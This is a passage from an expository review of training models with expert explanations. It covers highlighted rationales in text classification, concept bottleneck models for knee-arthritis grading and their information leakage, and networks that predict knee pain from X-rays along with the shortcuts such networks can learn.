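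With 1,000 training examples, explanations raised the accuracy of one of the larger models, BART-large, from 73.8% to 75.9% on the misleading cases. Explanations shuffled between examples lowered it to 71.3%, so their content seems to matter, not just the extra work of writing them. The differences are only about twice their standard errors. With more training data the benefit faded, and every model except BART-large became worse on at least some of the tests for shortcuts. Perhaps explanations supply information that a model could learn from the examples alone if it had enough of them.

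The type of explanation also mattered. On a test of common-sense questions, BART-large gained 2.2 points from explanations of why the right answer was right and lost 4.1 points from explanations of why the other answers were wrong. Shortening the second kind to the length of the first did not help.

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, examined a method that uses highlighted words to guide attention, the weights by which a network combines the words of a text. Their training loss penalised any mismatch between the attention in the network's top layer and the words people had highlighted. They trained on sentences from film reviews and tested on four other review collections, running each method 15 times.

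The penalty made no difference on ordinary test sentences. On a collection of full-length film reviews, the average F1 score (a balance of false alarms and misses) rose from 91.0 to 93.1, and on the other three collections it rose by 0.2 to 0.7. Most of these gains came from fewer bad runs.

The measurements don't support the idea that the improvement came from greater reliance on the highlighted words. Ferreira and colleagues scored how well the top layer's attention ranked highlighted words above the rest, on a scale where 50 is chance, and the score rose from 36 to 79. Of two measures that trace influence through the whole network, one rose only from 59 to 65 and the other stayed at 58. The network had apparently shifted its attention in the top layer but kept using other words in the layers below. Similarly, penalties on heatmaps had improved the heatmaps of garments more than the classifiers.

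The researchers then applied the penalty to attention across all layers and required the penalty to stay low. The same two measures rose to 88 and 77, so the network now relied on the highlighted words. Its F1 score fell from 94.4 to 91.1 on ordinary test sentences and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on each of the other collections. The obvious reading is that the words nobody highlighted carried a signal that held up across all five collections, and that the strict constraint made the network neglect it, as the rationales had. However, a strict requirement might also make training harder whichever words it favours.

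Hase and Bansal built an artificial task to find out when explanations can separate a cue from a shortcut. Each example is a row of 20 numbers, and the label depends on which of two particular numbers occurs more often. The pair to compare varies between examples according to 500 hidden entries, and each explanation reveals the entry for its example. With 5,000 training examples, a standard language model reached about 62% accuracy without explanations and 98% when it could look up explanations of similar past examples. With 50,000 examples but no explanations, it reached only 87%.

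Every row also contained a decoy pair. When the decoy always agreed with the true pair in training, explanations did not make the model prefer the true one, even if they named only the true pair. The model never saw the two pairs disagree, so it could not learn what the explanations meant. This is a problem for using explanations against shortcuts, because the data alone cannot rule out a shortcut that always holds in training.

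On three real datasets, looking up explanations changed accuracy by −0.35 to +0.63 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Hase and Bansal concluded that explanations help only when they add something the model could not easily infer, apply to other examples as well as their own, and are in a form the model can interpret.

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, repeated the attention method with four small language models on 14 tasks. The method raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, about what one would expect if it had no effect. The one clear exception was BERT, whose F1 score rose by 14% when it had to recognise arguments on topics absent from its training data, compared with 1% on familiar topics. The other three models showed no such gain on the new topics, so the improvement may have more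 to do with BERT than with rationales.

### Incomplete rationales

A rationale can fail by leaving out evidence. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators not to go out of their way to mark everything, so annotators had often only skimmed the passages they left unmarked, and it would be wrong to treat those passages as irrelevant. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) therefore modelled how an annotator who knows the right weights would choose what to highlight, and used each rationale as noisy evidence about those weights.

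Carton and colleagues measured the harm by removing words from the MultiRC rationales or adding irrelevant ones. BERT did better with a rationale than with the full text until about 40% of the rationale's words were missing. Doubling a rationale's length with irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and E-SNLI, a rationale needed more than 90% of its words to be of any use.

To test whether a rationale is complete, researchers remove it and measure how much worse the model does with the remaining text. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?*, using pathology reports from American cancer registries in which specialists had highlighted the words that identified where a cancer began. The highlights covered about 4% of the text. A model trained on full reports named the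 right site 88.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for one trained on reports without the highlights and 80.1% for one trained on the highlights alone.

Almost everything the model needed was therefore available outside the passages the specialists highlighted. Reports may repeat the diagnosis in several places, in which case the highlights are correct but redundant. The rest of the text may also contain accidental patterns, such as the habits of a particular laboratory. Metzner and colleagues consider both explanations, but testing on reports from the same registries cannot distinguish between them.

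### Disagreement between annotators

Annotators often agree on the label but highlight different passages. In the film-review study, four people agreed with one another on 92% to 97% of the labels. But one of them marked about 5 passages per review and another about 11, and 40% to 80% of one person's passages overlapped with another's, depending on the pair.

Much of this disagreement arises because some annotators marked passages more thoroughly than others. Between 76% and 91% of each annotator's passages overlapped with a passage someone else had marked. If so, pooling everyone's marks should work better than keeping only the unanimous ones, and Kamp and colleagues mostly found this with posts labelled for hate speech. An advantage for pooling also fits Carton and colleagues' finding that leaving a needed word out of the highlights does more harm than including an unnecessary one.

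Pooling does not help when people read the same words in opposite ways. In four cases, one annotator in the film-review study highlighted a passage as a reason to see the film and another marked part of it as a reason not to. One of these passages began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

### Persuasive but insufficient rationales

A rationale may also convince a reader but not be enough for a model. About a quarter of the MultiRC rationales led BERT to the wrong answer when it saw nothing else. BERT could answer 27% of those questions correctly from the full text, so for these, showing it only the rationale did harm.

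A FEVER example from Carton and colleagues concerns the claim that the film company Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The Wikipedia text mentions an agreement to produce films with Warner Bros. and then names a Chinese conglomerate, Wanda Group, as the parent company. The annotator left out the part about Wanda Group, so this rationale was also incomplete. The best model did select that part but still answered that the text supported the claim. A person infers that a subsidiary of one company is probably not a subsidiary of another, but the model evidently did not, and highlighting the right words could not supply that inference.

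Nobody in these studies found a reliable way to filter out insufficient rationales before training, though doing so would be useful. Carton and colleagues tried ignoring rationales from which BERT got the wrong answer, and accuracy stayed the same or fell. Metzner and colleagues filtered by a sufficiency score, with mixed results. Kamp and colleagues found that such scores did not predict which tasks would benefit.

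The difficulty arises partly because sufficiency is hard to measure. A text cut down to its highlighted words is unlike the texts the model was trained on, so the model may fail on it for that reason alone. Training the model on such fragments can instead inflate its accuracy. On E-SNLI, doing so raised accuracy to almost 100%, probably because the annotators had received different instructions for each label, so the pattern of highlighting revealed the label.

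### More labels and larger models

In another comparison, Metzner and colleagues started with 87,252 labelled reports and added either 96,679 highlights as extra training texts or the same number of newly labelled reports. The highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, and the new reports raised it to 90.3%. A second, stronger model went from 90.0% to 90.4% with highlights and to 90.8% with new reports. They advise spending annotators' time on new reports if accuracy is the goal, though they agree with Zaidan and colleagues that highlighting is most worthwhile when the annotator is already reading the document to label it.

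Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than a billion parameters. Hase and Bansal expected larger models to need explanations less, because they already encode more knowledge, but to be better at interpreting them.

Results with commercial language models are mixed. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect of adding human-written rationales to the prompt for a classification task. The F1 score rose by 18% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, but fell by 24% for the more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one setting with ten examples. Rationales written by a language model gave larger and steadier gains. The paper attributes this to the fixed structure of those rationales, in which the model assesses each component of a case, whether it is necessary, and what would change without it. People who highlight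 a passage or jot down a reason rarely go through those steps.

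## Grading knee arthritis through radiologists' concepts

To grade knee arthritis, radiologists first look at the gap between the bones, which narrows as cartilage wears away, at bone spurs along the edges of the joint, and at hardened bone beneath its surface (sclerosis). They then use these features to assign a Kellgren-Lawrence grade, from 0 for a healthy knee to 4 for severe disease. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to grade X-rays in the same two steps.

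### Three ways to train a concept bottleneck

A concept bottleneck combines two functions, g and f. The first, g, takes an X-ray x and estimates one number for each concept, such as the amount of narrowing. The second, f, computes the grade from those estimates alone, so the model's answer is f(g(x)). In the knee experiments, g was a large image network and f was a small three-layer network.

Let c be the concept values that radiologists recorded, y the grade they assigned, L_C the error on the concepts and L_Y the error on the grade. An independent bottleneck trains the two parts separately. It chooses g to minimise

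Σ L_C(g(x), c)

over the training X-rays, and f to minimise

Σ L_Y(f(c), y).

Here f learns from the radiologists' values, but in use it has to work with g's estimates. A sequential bottleneck trains g in the same way, holds it fixed, and then chooses f to minimise

Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y),

which lets f adjust to g's typical mistakes. A joint bottleneck trains both parts at once to minimise

Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

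Training a joint bottleneck can also shift g's concept estimates in whatever direction improves the predicted grade, and λ sets the penalty for the resulting concept errors. The model is end-to-end when λ is 0 and approaches the sequential bottleneck when λ is very large.

### What the radiologists supplied

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study that follows people who have knee arthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 data points from 4,172 patients, where each data point is one knee at one visit. They did not train on data from any patient in the test set.

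The researchers started with 18 concepts and kept ten: narrowing on the inner and outer sides of the joint, and bone spurs and sclerosis at four sites each. The other eight described cysts, calcium deposits and worn-down bone. Each was absent from at least 95% of the training X-rays, so the network had too few examples to learn it. Including these eight made the grades less accurate. A bottleneck can therefore leave out rare signs even when experts have listed them.

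Radiologists also assigned the grades that the model had to predict, and they used these same features to do so. This makes knee grading an easy case for a bottleneck, but it also means the task cannot reveal signs of disease that radiologists overlook. Such signs do not affect the grade, so a model can miss them without becoming less accurate. A later study used the same X-rays to predict patients' pain instead. The grade is also partly a matter of opinion. According to *ClinNet* (2026), radiologists often disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings, especially in the early stages of the disease.

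The study recorded the concepts in a way that ties them even more closely to the grade. Radiologists looked for bone spurs and sclerosis only in people who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else. A value above zero therefore implies that the patient reached grade 2 at some point. The zeros also made it impossible to tell most grade 0 knees from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, leaving a scale from 0 to 3.

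### Accuracy and data

Koh and colleagues ran the same comparison on 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, using 112 attributes, such as wing colour, as concepts. The knee column gives the root mean square error on the scale from 0 to 3, and the bird column gives the percentage of photographs assigned to the wrong species. The multitask model uses the concepts only as auxiliary targets.

| Model | Knee grade (error) | Bird species (% wrong) |
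|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5 |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2 |

On the knee task, the joint and sequential bottlenecks did slightly better than the end-to-end model. But the multitask model was almost as good, and its margin of error overlaps with theirs, so most of the gain may have come from the extra labels rather than from restricting the model to the concepts. On the bird task, every bottleneck did worse than the end-to-end model, and the multitask model did best.

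The larger benefit on the knees was needing less data. The sequential bottleneck, trained on about a quarter of the X-rays, matched the end-to-end model trained on all of them. Each of those X-rays needed ten concept readings as well as a grade, so radiologists' work falls by less than the number of X-rays does. Collecting the readings may still be worthwhile when a doctor has to look at the image anyway, as with highlighting passages in text.

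### When concepts save data

Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case where the saving has an exact limit. The input has d independent, normally distributed features with equal variance. Each of k concepts is a weighted sum of the features plus noise with variance σ_C², and the target is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The end-to-end model fits the target directly to the features by least squares, using n examples. An independent bottleneck fits the concepts to the features on n examples and the target to the concepts on another n.

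For large n, the end-to-end model's excess error (its error beyond the unavoidable noise) is about

d(σ_C² + σ_Y²) / n,

because it must estimate d weights from targets that contain both kinds of noise. The bottleneck's excess error is at most about

(dσ_C² + kσ_Y²) / n.

It still has to learn how d features determine the concepts, but the noise in the target does not affect that step. Only the k weights in f depend on the noisy targets. Dividing the two expressions gives the bound:

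bottleneck's excess error / end-to-end excess error ≤ ((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²).

With 10 concepts, 1,000 features, and target noise that has three times the variance of the concept noise, the bound is (0.03 + 1)/4, or about 0.26. Since both excess errors shrink in proportion to 1/n, the bottleneck needs about a quarter as many examples. If the concepts are much noisier than the target, the bound is close to 1 and most of the advantage disappears.

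The result assumes that all relationships are linear, that the features affect the target only through the listed concepts, and that the weights of different concepts are orthogonal, so no concept repeats another. The assumption that the list is complete matters most, because more data cannot make up for a missing concept. The bound also compares the models only on cases from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not show whether a bottleneck still works at a different hospital.

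### Correcting the concepts by hand

A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct the value for bone spurs, and f will recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing the model's estimates with the recorded values, starting with the concepts whose correction had helped most on validation data. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

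The simulated radiologist's readings always matched the archive, and they covered the same features that the grade is based on. The researchers suggest that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but add that showing this would require careful studies with people.

Replacing the predicted concept values with the true ones made a joint bottleneck with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on the concepts, slightly less accurate. These corrections also helped less when f was a single linear layer, even though the model had been about as accurate before them, and the researchers could not explain why.

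The independent bottleneck did best when all ten concepts were corrected, because its f had learned from true values. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) reports an error of 0.16 in that case. The ten readings therefore come close to determining the grade, and most of the bottleneck's ordinary error comes from g's estimates of them from the image.

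### Birds on swapped backgrounds

Koh and colleagues tested whether concepts protect against a shortcut by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test images, they shuffled the backgrounds among the species. The end-to-end model misclassified 62.7% of the test images, compared with 48.2% for the joint and independent bottlenecks and 49.6% for the sequential one.

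This is probably because species share attributes. A model can learn to associate a certain forest path with the black-billed cuckoo, but many species have black wings, and they appeared against many backgrounds, so the background predicts an attribute less well than it predicts a species.

The protection was only partial, since the bottlenecks still got almost half the images wrong. It also depended on how the researchers built the shortcut. If one hospital saw most of the severe cases and its scanner left a faint mark on every image, the mark would predict bone spurs and narrowing as well as the grade. Limiting f to those concepts would not help, because g could use the mark to estimate them. Koh and colleagues call their test a toy experiment and warn that they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

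### More information than the concept contains

When a bottleneck model has all ten concepts available, it is hard to tell whether it really grades knees by them. Margeloiu and colleagues therefore trained single-concept models for each of the ten. For comparison, they predicted the grade from the radiologists' own reading of each concept. The table gives the errors on the same scale as before.

| Source of the grade | One concept | All ten concepts |
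|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' readings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |

A joint bottleneck with a single concept was nearly as accurate as an end-to-end model, whichever concept it used. The true value of one concept is far from enough to predict the grade this accurately, so the model's estimate of the concept must have contained other information about the grade, a problem known as leakage. Leakage also makes the joint model's result with all ten concepts hard to interpret, because a model that can reach 0.44 with one concept may make little use of the other nine.

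The sequential bottleneck also leaked, though much less. Its error was lower than that of the radiologists' reading for nine of the ten concepts and equal to it for the tenth, even though g was trained without grades.

A small calculation shows how a joint model can do this. Suppose the radiologists recorded a narrowing of exactly 1 in a group of knees, of which a third have grade 1, a third grade 2 and a third grade 3. If g outputs 1 for all of these knees, f minimises its mean squared error by always outputting 2, which gives an error of 2/3. But g takes the whole X-ray as input, so if it can identify the grade, it can output 0.9 for grade 1, 1.0 for grade 2 and 1.1 for grade 3. A flexible f maps these outputs to the correct grades, so the error on the grade falls to 0. The error on the concept rises only to (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.007.

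With λ = 1, the value used for the knees, the joint objective falls from about 0.667 to 0.007. Raising λ makes g's steps smaller, but f can amplify those too. Every estimate still rounds to 1, so a check of concept accuracy would show no errors.

The same example shows how a correct intervention can do harm. If a radiologist sees 0.9 for a knee of grade 1 and changes it to the true value of 1, the function f then outputs 2.

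Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give a different explanation for leakage without joint training in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a sequential bottleneck to tell odd digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained neither digit. The true value of both concepts was always "no", so a model that used only those values would be right 50% of the time. Their model was right 69% of the time. A concept's estimated probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary g has learned for that concept. Different digits lie at different distances, so f can partly tell them apart.

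### Whether the model relies only on the experts' cues

Leakage makes a concept bottleneck closer to a soft constraint than the hard one it is in theory. Anything that g can find in the image and that predicts the answer may pass through the bottleneck, whether it is a real signal that radiologists overlook or the mark of a particular scanner.

The concepts' names can then mislead people about what the model uses. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer depended on three independent facts, but the model had concepts for only two of them. The true values of those two allow an AUROC of 0.875. The joint model reached 0.999 because its two estimates also carried information about the missing fact. The importance the model gave each concept also no longer matched its real importance. If a model relies on its "tremor" score to diagnose Parkinson's disease, tremor itself may still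 not be a strong sign of the disease in the data.

Even without leakage, g can estimate a concept from the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues found that heatmaps for "leg colour" did not highlight the bird's legs in either a joint or an independent bottleneck. Heatmaps are imperfect evidence, as the experiments with pasted garments showed, and Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that their heatmaps may not suit these models. But the way the birds were labelled also makes this behaviour likely. Crowdworkers labelled the attributes and often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same majority answer. A network that recognises the species from the bird's head can then give the right leg colour without looking at the legs.

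### Reducing leakage

Independent training is the simplest remedy. Since f is trained on the recorded values, it never learns to use small deviations from them. On the knees, the loss of accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance variation between training runs, but on the birds the independent bottleneck had an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 19.9% for the joint one.

A stricter version also rounds each concept to yes or no before passing it to f. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, regard such a model as free of leakage by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about the images. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) also warns of leakage through irrelevant concepts.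 Ten yes-or-no concepts can form 1,024 combinations, far more than are needed to encode four grades. Rounding also loses legitimate detail, such as the difference between a small bone spur and a large one.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing a concept's estimate ĉ with its true value c:

leakage = (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y),

or zero if the result is negative. Here I(ĉ, y) is the mutual information, which is how much knowing the estimate reduces uncertainty about the answer y, and H(y) is the uncertainty about y to begin with. They show why ordinary accuracy is no substitute. Two models trained on the same artificial data both got about 99% of the concepts and 99% of the answers right. After the researchers replaced all the estimates with true values, one model was as accurate as those values allow, and the other was 30 percentage points worse. The leakage score told the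 two models apart.

In their experiments, a larger λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and when λ was above about 10, the models often learned the main task badly. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using an f too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. They therefore recommend first trying to predict the answer from the true concept values. If even a flexible model does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and they conclude that the task does not suit a bottleneck unless more concepts can be added. The knee grades pass this test easily, with an error of 0.16.

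Other remedies limit what can pass through the concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes the information that the concepts retain about the image, and reports less leakage and higher accuracy on three collections of photographs. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) restricts which concepts can influence which answers.

A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts, though. When *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, one scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image and bypassed the concepts.

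### The case for allowing some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that researchers should stop trying to remove all leakage. Lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be useful. With 22 bird attributes, an independent bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a model with the same attributes and 500 extra units it could use freely identified 73.3%.

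Such a model might be expected to ignore the concepts, and corrections then would not help. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective:

λ × L_Y(the model's answer when all concepts have their true values, y).

This rewards the model for using the true values when it receives them, while the free units supply information the concepts lack. Corrections still improved the model's answers. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the model's five most heavily weighted inputs were also in the independent bottleneck's top five. That is about the same overlap as between two training runs of the independent bottleneck (4.45). Without the extra term, the overlap was 2.0.

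This is a good answer to blind spots, since the free units can pick up signals missing from the experts' list, but they can pick up shortcuts just as easily. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that concern but sets it aside as a general weakness of neural networks. That is harder to do for a hospital that chose a bottleneck specifically to stop its model from relying on chest drains.

### Clinical evaluations

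Results from a newer system that grades the same kind of knee X-ray are less favourable to a strict bottleneck. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) computed 50 measurements of joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis from 8,260 X-rays. A model limited to these measurements agreed with the radiologists' grades at a kappa of 0.629, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model that also received the image reached 0.844.

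Koh and colleagues found no such gap, but they had concept readings for every training X-ray. In the newer study, orthopaedic specialists annotated only 400 to 500 images for each feature. The system's gradings of bone spurs agreed poorly with the specialists' (an average kappa of 0.38), and its sclerosis detector had an AUROC of only 0.61. The gap may therefore be due more to badly measured concepts than to the concepts themselves.

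Irfan and colleagues also tested what the combined model relied on. When they set the joint-space measurements to zero, the share of grade 4 knees that the model correctly identified fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees from 76% to 19%. Setting the bone-spur or sclerosis measurements to zero changed the overall agreement by less than 0.01. The researchers take this as a sign that the model follows clinical logic, in which joint space matters most in advanced disease. But radiologists also use bone spurs to define the grade. The model may have ignored the spur measurements because they were poor, and detected the spurs from the image instead.

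Similar tests on ultrasound images are open to similar doubt. In *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026), two radiologists agreed that heatmaps for the concepts highlighted the right regions. Setting every concept score above 0.1 to zero lowered the AUROC of the diagnosis from 0.867 to 0.702. This drop shows that the diagnosis depended on the scores, but it could also have occurred if the scores had leaked information beyond the concepts.

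Doctors sometimes play only a small part in such evaluations. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* (2026), one radiologist rated the model's reasoning on 20 cases. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) used a simulated clinician to correct every wrong concept, which raised the AUROC by 0.011 for breast masses, 0.034 for breast calcifications and 0.139 for lung nodules. The paper notes that the simulation assumes the clinician already knows which concepts are wrong.

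The most detailed study of corrections covers breast ultrasound. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, used three collections of images with six kinds of expert description, such as the shape of a lesion's margin. On the public BUS-BRA collection, a radiologist and a sonographer described each lesion independently, and a senior reader settled their disagreements. The researchers then inserted these descriptions as corrections and split the effect on the model's loss into two parts:

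loss after correction = loss before + harm − gain.

Harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that made a prediction worse, and gain is the average decrease from corrections that made one better. A model whose predictions never changed in response to corrections would have zero harm and zero gain, so low harm alone is not a reason to prefer a model.

Lai and colleagues compared training for the average correction with training for the worst one. They gave both models the same starting predictions, so only the response to corrections could differ. Training for the worst case reduced the harm from corrections, but it reduced the gain by more in all 21 combinations of training and test data, so the corrected predictions were worse overall than with training for the average.

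In all six training combinations that left out at least one collection, preparing for the worst case raised the loss after correction most on a collection the model had not seen. When the researchers trained on a private hospital collection, for example, the loss rose by 0.009 on that collection and by 0.140 on one of the public ones.

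## Predicting knee pain from the same X-rays

Koh and colleagues trained their networks to predict the radiologists' grade. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the same 36,369 observations to predict how much pain the patients reported.

Pierson and colleagues wanted to explain why Black Americans with knee arthritis report more pain than white Americans, even when radiologists give their X-rays the same grade. Earlier research had mostly attributed this to causes outside the knee, such as stress. They considered another possibility, that the grade misses some of the damage. Kellgren and Lawrence, who published the grading scale in 1957, had developed it on white British patients.

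The two explanations call for different treatment. Physiotherapy, drugs and surgery act on the knee itself, while psychosocial support addresses causes outside it.

### Measuring the gap

Patients answered questions about how often and how badly their knee hurt during activities such as straightening it. The answers give a score from 0 (the worst pain) to 100 (none), with a standard deviation of 16.2 in this dataset. Pierson and colleagues set aside 1,295 patients for testing before any analysis and trained on the other 2,877. In the test group, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse on average than the rest, 97% of whom were white.

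To find out how much of this gap a measure of severity accounts for, the researchers fitted the regression

pain = a + b × Black + c × severity,

where "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. Without the severity term, b is the whole gap of 10.6 points. With it, b is the gap that remains between patients whose knees are equally severe by that measure. Using the radiologists' grade as the measure leaves 9.7 points, so the grade accounts for about 9% of the gap. Using the network's prediction leaves 6.1 points, so the prediction accounts for 43%.

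The table gives the results for three comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Gap between | Size in points | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network's score accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9% (3 to 16) | 43% (33 to 56) |
| Incomes below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 16% (5 to 29) | 32% (18 to 50) |
| Patients without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 8% (−1 to 18) | 30% (18 to 44) |

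The comparison was fair to the grade. The researchers first converted it into a prediction of pain, with a separate value for each of its five levels, so they did not have to assume that each step up the scale adds the same amount of pain. They also tried the radiologists' measure of joint-space narrowing in place of the grade, and it accounted for only 6% of the racial gap.

### Nineteen features as auxiliary targets

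The network did not ignore the radiologists. For each training example, it minimised

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ Σⱼ (Cⱼ − Ĉⱼ)²

Y is the pain the patient reported, and Ŷ is the network's prediction of it. Cⱼ is the radiologists' reading of feature j, rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and Ĉⱼ is the network's estimate of that reading. The 19 features in the sum are the grade and the 18 signs, such as bone spurs and narrowing, from which Koh and colleagues selected their ten concepts. The researchers tried several settings, including values of λ, and kept those that predicted pain best on held-back data.

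The 19 features are therefore auxiliary targets. Predicting them trains the network to detect bone spurs and narrow joints, but the network computes Ŷ from the image, not from the estimates Ĉⱼ. If the X-ray contains a sign of pain unrelated to the 19 features, using that sign lowers the first term of the loss and need not raise the second. A concept bottleneck with the same features could use the sign only through leakage.

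The network is also free to use shortcuts. If a mark left by a particular clinic's scanner predicts pain, this loss does not penalize the network for using it.

It is unclear how much the radiologists' features helped, because Pierson and colleagues published no comparison with a network trained on pain alone. *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain* (Hill, Byrum and colleagues, 2023) trained such a network on X-rays from the same initiative. It explained 14% of the variation in pain, while Pierson and colleagues' 2021 network explained 16%. However, Hill and colleagues used a single knee at low resolution, while Pierson and colleagues used both knees at a much higher resolution and combined the predictions of five networks. Those differences could easily account for the gap of two percentage points.

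### Blind spots in the cues and in the label

A model can miss what an expert misses because of the cues it may use or because of the label it learns to predict. A network that Pierson and colleagues trained to check their methods illustrates the second case. It had the same design as their pain model but predicted the radiologists' grades instead, and its predictions matched them closely (an R² of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). It could use anything in the image but, like the networks of Koh and colleagues, gained nothing from features that the radiologists ignored.

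A bottleneck trained on pain would have the opposite problem, because its label would reflect what patients feel but it could use only the signs on the radiologists' list. The study contains a rough test of what such a model would lose. For 22% of the observations, radiologists had also read an MRI scan, which shows cartilage and other soft tissue that an X-ray does not. In this group, their MRI readings and X-ray features together explained 16% of the variation in pain, while the network explained 20% from the X-ray alone. The researchers had reduced the MRI readings to ten yes-or-no variables, so some of the difference may come from lost detail.

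Replacing an expert's judgment with a patient's outcome does not guarantee a better label. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* (Grote and Keeling, 2022) mentions an algorithm for allocating health resources that used health costs as its measure, which can put Black patients at a disadvantage. Costs reflect the care people received, so they understate the needs of someone who needed care but didn't get it.

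Reported pain has a different weakness, which is that it depends on stress, other illnesses and culture as well as on the knee. If one group of patients reports more pain for such reasons, a network can improve its predictions by inferring a patient's group from the X-ray. Using pain as the label therefore removes one source of blind spots, but it makes this shortcut much more useful than it would be for predicting the radiologists' grade.

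### What the score adds to the grade

The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain (confidence interval 13% to 19%), compared with 10% for the grade (8% to 13%). For a single patient, this is a small improvement. Guessing the average for everyone would give a typical error of about 16.2 points, using the grade reduces it to about 15.4, and using the network's score reduces it to about 14.8. Pierson and colleagues reply that a measure can explain little of the variation between individuals and still explain much of the difference between groups. That is true, since individual differences partly cancel out in a group's average, but it also means that a modest bias in the score could have a large effect on the result.

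To test whether the network had only learned a finer version of the grade, the researchers divided its score into five levels, each with as many knees as the corresponding level of the grade. This coarser score still explained 15% of the variation in pain, and it agreed with the grade for only 49% of knees.

The network also did more than reweight the known features. The 19 features together accounted for 73% of the variation in its score. The remaining 27% also predicted pain, so it was not all noise. A 1-point difference in the score went with a 0.94-point difference in reported pain among all patients, and a 0.95-point difference (0.80 to 1.10) among patients with the same radiographic features.

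This is less decisive than it looks, because many of the zeros recorded for bone spurs and sclerosis belong to patients whom radiologists never checked for them. A network that detected small spurs in these patients would appear to have found something new. Some of the 27% may therefore be cues that radiologists already know but did not record.

Later visits provide better evidence that the score reflects disease. Among patients with the same grade at the start, those with worse scores tended to have a worse grade at follow-up. The effect was small, with each standard deviation of the score corresponding to 0.07 standard deviations of the grade. Something visible in the X-ray, such as excess weight, could also produce this pattern.

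Hill and colleagues' 2023 network produced similarly suggestive results. It flagged 56% of the 710 grade 0 knees with noticeable pain. But a classifier with a similar pain threshold also wrongly flagged 39% of the less painful knees in the full test set, so 56% is not impressive.

Pierson and colleagues could not say which features of the knee their network used. They present the result as evidence that much of the extra pain comes from inside the knee, but Grote and Keeling object that Pierson's team offers no causal explanation for this.

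### Beer and refried beans

Brandon Hill and Peter Schilling, who worked on the 2023 pain network, soon became more sceptical of this kind of evidence. In 2024, they and Frances Koback trained networks to predict from the initiative's knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, which nobody expects a knee to show. The networks reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

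The networks probably predicted beer and bean consumption by recognising who the patients were and where they had been scanned. ZME Science reports that networks could identify a patient's sex from these X-rays with 98.7% accuracy, the clinic with 98.2% and the patient's race with 92.1%. If men drink more beer than women, or people near one clinic eat more beans than people near another, a network can use that difference to predict better than chance. The association may be real in the data, but it provides no information about knees.

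A model could also plausibly predict pain by identifying the clinic where an X-ray was taken. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, found that the initiative's clinics differed significantly in their patients and patient outcomes.

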